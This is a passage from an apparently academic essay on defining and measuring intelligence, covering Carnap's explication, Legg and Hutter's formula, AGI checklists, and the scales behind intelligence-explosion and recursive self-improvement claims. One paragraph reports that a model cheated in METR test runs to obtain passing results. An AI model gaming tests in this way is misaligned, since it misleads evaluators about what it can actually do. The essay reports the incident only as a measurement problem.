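The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, he described it as turning "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one. He judged the new concept by four standards: whether it is similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws or proving theorems), and simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity counts only once a candidate has satisfied the other three.

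Carnap's example of explication was replacing "warmer" with temperature. The match is imperfect, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Physicists accepted the mismatch because temperature appears in simple laws about gases and "feels warmer" does not. An explication can therefore be better or worse for some purpose, but it isn't true or false the way a thermometer reading is.

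Carnap also wanted people to clarify the old concept with informal explanations and examples before replacing it. For intelligence, this means first separating the meanings that the substitution test reveals, because otherwise an exact definition may replace the wrong one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies Carnap's method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. He asks what conditions a concept of AGI must meet to do its job, rather than what AGI really is. Here the job is to check claims about machines that improve themselves.

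### Turing's definition of computation

Alan Turing's account of computable functions is the most successful explication in this area. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only a rough idea of a computable function. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, describes it as a function whose values one can work out step by step, following a finite set of instructions that fixes every step in advance. This idea is enough to show that a function is computable, since one only has to produce the instructions, but it is too rough to show that a function is not computable, which requires ruling out every possible set of instructions.

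In 1936 Turing replaced the informal idea of computability with an exact definition. A function is computable in his sense if a simple machine can compute it by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. He then proved that no such machine can solve certain problems, such as deciding, for every machine of this kind, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

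To get from there to "nobody has a method for this", we also need the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every step-by-step method. This is the Church–Turing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives in several equivalent forms. The evidence for it is strong. Alonzo Church's definition looks nothing like Turing's but covers exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a step-by-step method that computes any other function. But on the usual view nobody can prove the thesis, because the idea of a "step-by-step method" is informal.

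Every formal result about intelligence needs a bridge premise, an unproved statement that the formal notion in the theorem matches the ordinary notion in the claim it is used to support. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, think that the question "is this system intelligent?" cannot be tested without an agreed definition. They also accept that nobody can verify a definition by experiment or proof, so they defend their own by argument. Turing's bridge premise gains much of its support from the agreement between independent definitions of computability. Definitions of intelligence often disagree about the same machine, so they provide no such support.

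### Squeezing arguments

There is a way to make a bridge premise easier to accept. The logician Georg Kreisel introduced it in a 1967 paper, and as *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) recounts, it still plays a part in debates about logical validity. An argument is valid in the ordinary sense if its conclusion follows from its premises. For arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", Kreisel's reasoning goes as follows:

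1. If one can derive the conclusion from the premises by the formal rules, the argument is valid in the ordinary sense.
2. If the argument is valid in the ordinary sense, no mathematical structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
3. If there is no such structure, one can derive the conclusion by the formal rules. (This is a theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved.)

Each of the three conditions implies the next, and the last implies the first, so the same arguments satisfy all three. The vague notion is implied by one exact notion and implies the other, and the theorem shows that the two exact notions cover the same arguments.

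Peter Smith has tried to squeeze the notion of a computable function in the same way. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, he argues that one can, in a sense, informally prove the Church–Turing thesis, and concedes that this is very much a minority view. The mathematician Tim Chow objected to a similar suggestion in a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*. He wrote that only the part about the exact notions is mathematical, and that one still has to affirm that the informal concept lies between them. Chow is right that some assumption must still link the informal concept to the exact notions, but the squeeze replaces one large assumption with two smaller ones, such as steps 1 and 2 above, which hardly anyone doubts.

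A machine that beats every person at every mental task is surely more intelligent than any human being. That condition is sufficient. A necessary condition is that, for each person, the machine beats that person at some mental task. A chess program meets the necessary condition but comes nowhere near the sufficient one, so no theorem can show that the two are equivalent. An author therefore needs to choose a definition of intelligence only when discussing a machine that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

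### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express each part mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins while the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will switch. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but this covers many goals because an environment can give reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle.

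The intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
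- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite number. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, arguing that intelligent people prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer is marked wrong on IQ tests.

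The resulting order looks sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, which does very well in one rather complex environment and badly everywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher than either, and higher still if it remembers more of the past or looks further ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. The definition does well on similarity, at least for these clear cases, and is exact once somebody has chosen the reference machine.

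### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. If K is 1 for the first environment and 3 for the second, the weights are 2⁻¹ and 2⁻³, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.125. Another reference machine might have a short built-in command for environment 2 and none for environment 1, just as drawing a circle takes one line in some programming languages and twenty in others. If this swaps the two values of K, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.125.

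If A rewrites itself and becomes B, its intelligence falls by three quarters when measured with the first machine and quadruples when measured with the second, and nothing about the agent's behaviour shows which description is right.

Legg and Hutter point out that K is nearly independent of the reference machine. Changing machines alters K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which should be small for reasonable machines. A small change in K matters little when comparing the complexity of very long strings, but it can matter a lot for weights, where K is an exponent. Even a 100-bit translator can change the relative weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

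Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. They constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to one peculiar environment. It behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed course of action, and pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine obeys out of what they call the fear of going to hell, unless obedience already promises next to nothing. Three results follow:

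- AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights.
- For any given AIXI, some choice of weights brings its score close to zero while other agents score close to 1.
- Any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score for some choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable average over all machines, but no such average exists. Another proposal requires a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement also may not exclude much. Programs from the ordinary machine need at most ten extra bits to run on a machine that makes AIXI obey whenever obedience promises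 more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

Another theorem in the same paper is that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Once two agents with different expected rewards act differently, some environment rewards the first forever for its choice and gives the second nothing. A successor that does better than its predecessor in one environment therefore does worse in another. People ignore such cases when they call one system better than another, because hardly anyone would mind a loss in an environment that exists only to punish the system. Every such comparison therefore depends on a judgement about which environments matter, and in Legg and Hutter's formula that judgement is in the choice of machine.

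### A score that nobody can compute

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could compute the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Finding K requires ruling out shorter programs, some of which never finish running, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. People can only approximate the score by sampling environments and estimating their complexity, which produces an operational measure that depends on the sample and the estimate they choose.

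The definition is also a poor guide to practical intelligence, because an agent's use of time and memory has no effect on its score. The formula treats an agent as a rule that links histories to actions, so a program that takes a second over each move has the same score as one that takes a million years, if they make the same moves. AIXI has the highest score, but nobody can build it. Leike and Hutter add that ordinary computable agents can score as close to AIXI as one likes by storing enough of its early moves in a table, since later rewards count for little in their version. If the environment can send ten different signals, a table for the first hundred steps needs more than 10⁹⁹ entries, which is impossible in practice.

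Under this definition, self-improvement cannot increase intelligence without limit, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards, so no score can exceed 1. The definition does not settle how far that limit is above the human level. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, it also makes it possible, in principle, to check whether one version of a program scores higher than another. It does not establish whether a real machine could raise its own score, or how quickly. If a system rewrites its code to run a thousand times faster and otherwise behaves the same, its score does not change, although Chalmers relied on this kind of gain to make the process fast.

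### Learning efficiency instead of skill

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that takes resources into account. As Aguilera Briones summarises it, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, so skill alone is not enough. Sritriratanarak and Garcia draw the same distinction, using the example of a table that lists the best output for every possible input. If the task is small enough, a system with such a table performs perfectly without any intelligence.

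Suppose two programs both win 90% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten thousand. They have the same skill, but the first learned from a thousandth of the experience. The comparison is fair only if neither program had been exposed to anything similar before, so anyone who uses the definition needs to know what a system had already learned. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to address this by using puzzles that are new to the system and easy for people.

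Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and connect his definition to the question of whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child may learn faster. They see this as a difference of time scale. Someone who solves a problem immediately may only be relying on experience, and someone who solves it eventually may only have been patient enough to try every possibility.

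Chollet's definition offers a way to test whether a system has become a better learner or only more skilled. A machine that memorises a library becomes more skilled, but not necessarily better at learning. To tell the difference, one could give the old and new versions the same unfamiliar tasks and count the examples each needs. Learning efficiency is close to what recursive self-improvement requires, because a system that learns faster might also learn to design AI faster. But the definition does not guarantee that efficiency at puzzles carries over to designing AI. It also does not specify how to weigh examples against computing power, so a successor that needs half the examples but ten times the computation could count as better or worse.

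Sritriratanarak and Garcia define learning as improving some part of a system's reasoning without harming unrelated parts. By this definition, a neural network that can't get better at recognising one class of inputs without losing accuracy on another can learn nothing more until somebody enlarges it. Anyone who claims that such a system could go on learning forever is therefore also claiming that its storage could go on growing, a claim that can be checked separately.

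### The abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their standard from psychology. In their definition, AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive abilities. They divided cognition into ten broad abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100, and a full score signifies AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

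| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

People can obtain this score, unlike Υ, by giving a system the tasks and marking the answers by hand. The total is less informative than the rows above it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. An AI that scores 90% on speed but cannot store any new long-term memories still gets nine points for speed, and he asks whether anyone would call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score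 in one ability can make up for a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would give both models zero because of their memory scores.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so the weights affect only the size of its lead. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15 and GPT-5 about 32, reducing the lead from 30 points to about 17.

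The definition makes Chalmers's first premise much easier to check, since that premise concerns AI at about the level of an average human. It helps little with the other two, which concern AI beyond the top of the scale. GPT-5 already scores ten out of ten in mathematics, and a machine that proved a major new theorem every hour would get the same score. Once the total score had reached 100, an intelligence explosion would not change it. The ten abilities also do not include designing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

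Aguilera Briones examined the claim that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. He assessed it under five families of definitions and a sixth position that rejects the question. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Chollet's definition and the ten-abilities definition, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so the details need independent checking, but the disagreement is plausible because the definitions measure different things. More test results alone will not settle which definition a forecaster had in mind.

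### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a system as general only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, data and time. To count as AGI in this relative sense, a system must meet nine conditions. The simplest is breadth, which requires the system to reach a stated level of performance on all but a small share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. The others include learning new tasks quickly, combining skills, and accurately estimating its chance of success.

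Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. The result is hardly surprising, but it gives readers a good reason to ask which tasks any claim about general intelligence covers. Majumdar concludes that an AGI forecast that doesn't specify the tasks is undefined, not merely false. That is too strong for many forecasts, because their context makes the tasks fairly clear, just as people understand "Tyson is stronger" without a list of lifts.

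He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but his theorem supports a weaker claim. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails on at most 5% of tasks, weighted by the distribution, and the one task it cannot do currently has no weight. It would lose its generality only if that task received more than 5% of the weight, so a shift of 1% would make no difference. Tiny shifts matter only for a system that is already close to the failure limit.

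Majumdar's result on self-certification has the most direct bearing on self-improvement. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar applies this to AGI, which in his sense depends only on behaviour. He infers that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is AGI, and that no agent can contain such a procedure. In his view, this makes any scheme of recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if the machine has to certify its own generality or its successor's.

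The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible agent, but not a correct verdict on one agent. A self-improving machine needs a verdict only on the successor it has built, and it could choose a design that is easy to check. The theorem also may not apply when budgets are strict. If an agent must finish within a fixed number of steps and the list of tasks is finite, one can run it on all of them, however long that takes.

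A machine also doesn't need to be certain that its successor is better. Chalmers's conditions require only that each system can build a sufficiently better one, and a system can do that without proving that it has. Suppose it tests its successor on 300 tasks drawn at random from the distribution, and the successor passes them all. A successor that failed on 1% of tasks or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Engineers accept this kind of statistical evidence for brakes and aircraft parts.

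Of these definitions, Majumdar's comes closest to practical intelligence because it includes the budget. It makes a claim such as "the new version solves more of these tasks than the old one on the same budget" fully checkable. If the tasks are designing and training AI systems, the claim is also relevant to recursive self-improvement. Whoever makes the claim still has to choose the tasks, and the bridge premise is then that success on those tasks is what would drive further improvement.

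## When claims about growth need a scale of measurement

If we only know that a new version of a program solves more tasks than the old one, we can say that it is better but not by how much. Claims about an intelligence explosion are usually more quantitative. They describe machines that are 10% more intelligent than their makers, or abilities that grow exponentially or in proportion to one another. Each of these descriptions needs a scale with a unit.

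### Rankings, steps and percentages

The finishing order of a race is a ranking, so it doesn't show whether the runner-up lost by a second or an hour. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires only a ranking, as does Chalmers's definition of AI+, an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

"At least ten points more" requires a scale whose steps are all the same size. "10% more" also requires a zero that means "none", because a percentage depends on where counting starts. If a room is at 20°C (68°F), adding 10% gives 22°C when calculated in Celsius, about 24°C when calculated in Fahrenheit, and 49°C when calculated from absolute zero. "Proportionate" and "exponential" also require a zero that means "none", since exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period.

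Even whether a score goes to infinity can depend on the scale. Suppose a system's score after t years is x = 1/(1 − t). It starts at 1, reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and passes every finite number before the year is over. Mathematicians call the point t = 1 a singularity. If we instead score every system with y = 1 − 1/x, the ranking of systems does not change, because a higher x always means a higher y. But 1/x equals 1 − t, so y = t, and the new score rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate over the year.

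Both scores can describe something real. If a system gets a share y of its tasks right, x is the average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first mistake. At y = 0.9 that is 10 tasks, and at y = 0.99 it is 100. The philosopher Toby Ord gives much the same example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where the time between failures goes to infinity as the percentage of right answers reaches 100%. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

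Rescaling cannot remove every singularity. The logarithm of x also goes to infinity at t = 1, but more slowly. Ord shows that if there is a singularity in one measure, there is also one in the other, as long as neither can grow without bound while the other stays finite. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm can therefore change whether growth counts as exponential, but not whether it is heading for a singularity.

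*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) deals with the problem by assuming axioms that allow the measure of capability to be changed only by multiplying it by a constant and adding another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This rules out a switch from x to y. Anyone applying the theorems to a real system still has to find a measure of its ability that satisfies the axioms.

### The proportionality thesis on three scales

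The exact version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis compares ratios. In his reply to critics, Chalmers states the thesis with differences, so that an increase of δ in the designer yields an increase of δ in the design. Whether either version is true can depend on the scale. In this made-up example, each machine is the best that the one before it could build:

| Scale | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
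|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Logarithm of x (base 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 − 1/x | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

If we measure intelligence by x, each machine is ten times as intelligent as its maker, so the ratio version holds. With the logarithm, each machine is one point above its maker, so the difference version holds, but the ratio version fails because the gains fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. With 1 − 1/x, the gains shrink tenfold with every generation and no machine reaches 1. The machines and their ranking are the same in all three rows, so we can't use them to test the thesis until someone specifies a scale.

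The last row looks like the case Drew McDermott had in mind when he objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Start from 100 and add 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. The gains add up to 20, so no machine passes 120 however many generations follow. The gains have to shrink quickly for there to be a limit. If they were 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the number of the generation), the fourth machine would be past 120 and later machines would eventually pass any level, though reaching 200 would take 12,367 generations.

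Chalmers's minimum gain of δ per generation excludes such a series, so the dispute becomes whether each step will occur. But a minimum gain is only as meaningful as the scale used to measure it. Someone could rescore the machines in the halving series by how many times the distance to 120 has halved. The machines at 110, 115 and 117.5 would then score 1, 2 and 3, and every later generation would gain one more point forever. The rescored series satisfies Chalmers's definition, but nobody would call it an explosion if a machine at 120 were only slightly better than people at anything that matters.

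Chalmers's version with two capacities guards against this trick because it requires a high enough G to guarantee any level of H, the capacity people care about. If H is scientific output, rescoring the machines makes G grow without limit, but H still can't exceed what a machine at 120 can produce, so the condition fails. The argument then depends on an empirical link between G and something with its own unit, such as discoveries per year.

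Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against diminishing returns. His reasons for doubting them are that computational space is vast, evolution is unlikely to have come near its limits, and more intelligent systems would invent new methods where old ones ran out. He thinks his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what he calls the structure of intelligence space, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators on his article focused on either.

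Chalmers also has a fallback argument that needs no scale of intelligence. He considers a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would be about 158 million times as fast as the project, and speed has a true zero and a unit. He thinks such a being would come close to AI++ even if nobody could improve its algorithms further.

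### Whether growth lasts

A scale makes a growth claim meaningful, but the claim still needs evidence that the growth continues. Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example covers only a single point on the curve. Sceptics can accept that the proportionality thesis held at some moment in the history of computing but deny that it would keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing's time is also an especially favourable point to choose, because the easy discoveries were still available.

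Extrapolating growth can fail even when the quantity is easy to measure, and Thorstad's best example is world population. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew exponentially or even faster. A well-known 1960 model fitted the data with a curve of the same family as x = 1/(1 − t) and implied an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

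He expects machine intelligence to slow down for similar reasons. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry needed vastly more money and labour to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of the work in a program becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the program runs only ten times faster.

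These figures have clear units, which makes them stronger evidence than the Turing example, but they all come from human research. In the disputed scenario, better machines also supply more research labour. The outcome then depends on whether the labour grows faster than the difficulty, and Thorstad's figures cover only the difficulty.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware beneath it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. But a 33-million-fold increase is also about 25 doublings, and "computers have moved up 25 steps" does not sound implausible. Without a unit of intelligence, neither description is right or wrong. The calculation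 is effective against anyone who projects growth in hardware and calls it growth in intelligence, but it does not establish how fast intelligence grew.

The same difficulty affects his evidence from performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs, with similar patterns in protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. These ratings use the Elo system, and as Ord points out, an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm. On the usual scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a given opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

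Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and the odds of winning are such a measure for chess. But this measure does little to support their case, because a program with enormous odds of winning at chess may be no better at designing programs.

### Index points and hours of human work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many systems on many benchmarks by estimating each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. As with Elo ratings, the zero and the size of a point are conventions. Epoch gives GPT-4, from March 2023, about 126 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points, but this does not make GPT-5 19% more capable, just as 24°C is not 20% warmer than 20°C.

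A point on the index can still be expressed in terms of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared each model's index score with the computing power used to train it. They estimate that ten times as much computing power goes with about 15 more points, so one point corresponds to roughly 17% more computing power.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures them by time horizon. It gives a system tasks that skilled people have also done, records how long the people took, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another, but this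 does not mean that the system with the longer horizon is twice as intelligent.

METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. (METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth or so.) The two models are 24 points apart on Epoch's index, while their horizons differ by a factor of 61, or about six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to around four points. According to Epoch's September 2026 page on the trend, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in June 2026 that horizons double roughly every four months. Two journalists could agree on all these facts and still report either steady progress or an exponential explosion, depending on which measure they used.

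METR's measure has other problems despite its exact unit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its test runs, meaning that it got a passing result in a way the task did not allow. In June 2026 METR reported a horizon for the model of about 11 hours with those runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

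Going from 11 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. The two numbers measure different things, since a cheated run may show some kind of ability but doesn't show that the model can do the task. Anyone who cites a horizon to support a claim about growth therefore needs to state the scoring rule and apply the same rule to earlier models.

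Even with perfect scoring, the time horizon would also be a limited measure. Ord observes that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they are. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might handle much harder tasks with far less computing power. He says the time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures, which can become infinite without other measures of ability doing so.

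### Growth equations without the word "intelligence"

Researchers who build mathematical models of self-improvement have mostly given up trying to put a number on intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) shifted attention to returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when its own work goes into improving it. Later models replace the mind with a research process whose inputs and outputs have units. Many of them start from one equation:

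Ȧ = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of the technology, Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant and r expresses the returns. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, A goes to infinity in finite time. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), the curve from the start of the section.

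The value of r depends on how A is measured as well as on the machines. If A follows that curve, the same progress measured as 1 − 1/A rises at a constant speed, which corresponds to r = 0. A claim that r is greater than 1 is therefore uninformative until its author defines A.

A common choice for A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with half the computing power, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the performance of the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency has a true zero and a natural unit, and researchers can measure it without deciding what intelligence is.

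If AI can do the research as well as people can, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of computers can run, and those researchers can raise efficiency further. Two effects weaken this feedback. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so research output rises only as the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by A to the power β. Ord, following a model that Tom Davidson and colleagues built on the work of the economist Charles Jones, combines these effects to get r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

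If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, because 2 to the power 0.2 is about 1.15. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 10½ months and the third about 9. Continuing this way, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 7.7 years. With β = 1 instead, each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 19%, and there would be no singularity.

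Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because the model increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on their own intelligence.

Ord also shows that the equation makes singularities look easier to reach than they are. It treats improvement as continuous, but a real AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He proves that A reaches a singularity only if the gains add up to infinity, which they don't in McDermott's case, and the generation times add up to a finite number, which requires them to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's endless series. If the generation time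 can't fall below some minimum, no amount of improvement per generation produces a singularity.

Suppose each doubling in the run above is one generation, and no generation can take less than a month. The doubling time would fall to that minimum after 18 doublings and about seven years. From then on, A would double every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. Ord stresses that ruling out a singularity does not make the process safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

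His results extend Thorstad's complaint about local evidence to evidence against a singularity. Whether A reaches a singularity depends on returns over the whole future of the process, so high returns for a while don't prove that it will, or low returns that it won't. For example, if A's monthly growth rate were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and kept rising by ten points a month, A would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date, even though those first three rates would look like the approach to a singularity.

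### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. He asks whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development. His measure x is the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a fixed standard of quality, so that a rise of 0.69 means costs have halved. He describes it as a local coordinate and explicitly not as a universal measure of intelligence. The condition for self-amplification is

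R = χa/σ > 1

- a is the gain in research productivity that a small rise in x would bring if nothing got in the way.
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder as x rises.

In his basic model, more money or more researchers would speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, and a process with R just above 1 might at first be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

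Burtsev ran the model with today's ability at 0 and the limit of current methods at 1. He placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and changed only the strength of the feedback, a:

| Feedback strength a | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

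Feedback shortens the second period far more than the first, even when a is 0.5 and R never reaches 1. In every run, R is below 1 as the system approaches the limit, so self-amplification is temporary unless somebody discovers better methods. Burtsev says the runs are not forecasts. He chose the 24 years to match expert surveys, and nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ.

The years also depend on where he put the thresholds. Without feedback, the time to reach x in his model is 24 × x/(1 − x) years. Moving superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.7 would shorten the second period from 72 years to 32, and moving it to 0.9 would lengthen the period to 192. The choice of threshold matters here about as much as weak feedback does, and no measurement supports any of the three values.

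The threshold of 1 also depends on the scale. Suppose that one laboratory follows another along the same path. When the laggard is at x = 1, the leader is at 1.10, and when the laggard is at 2, the leader is at 2.09. The lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.09, so R is below 1. If we drop the logarithm and measure how many times cheaper the tasks have become, the lead grows from 0.29 to 0.70, so the same head start is amplifying. Burtsev's choice of a logarithm is reasonable, because it makes R about percentage gains in efficiency, but whether progress counts as "self-amplifying" depends on that choice.

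### When the scale of capability cancels out

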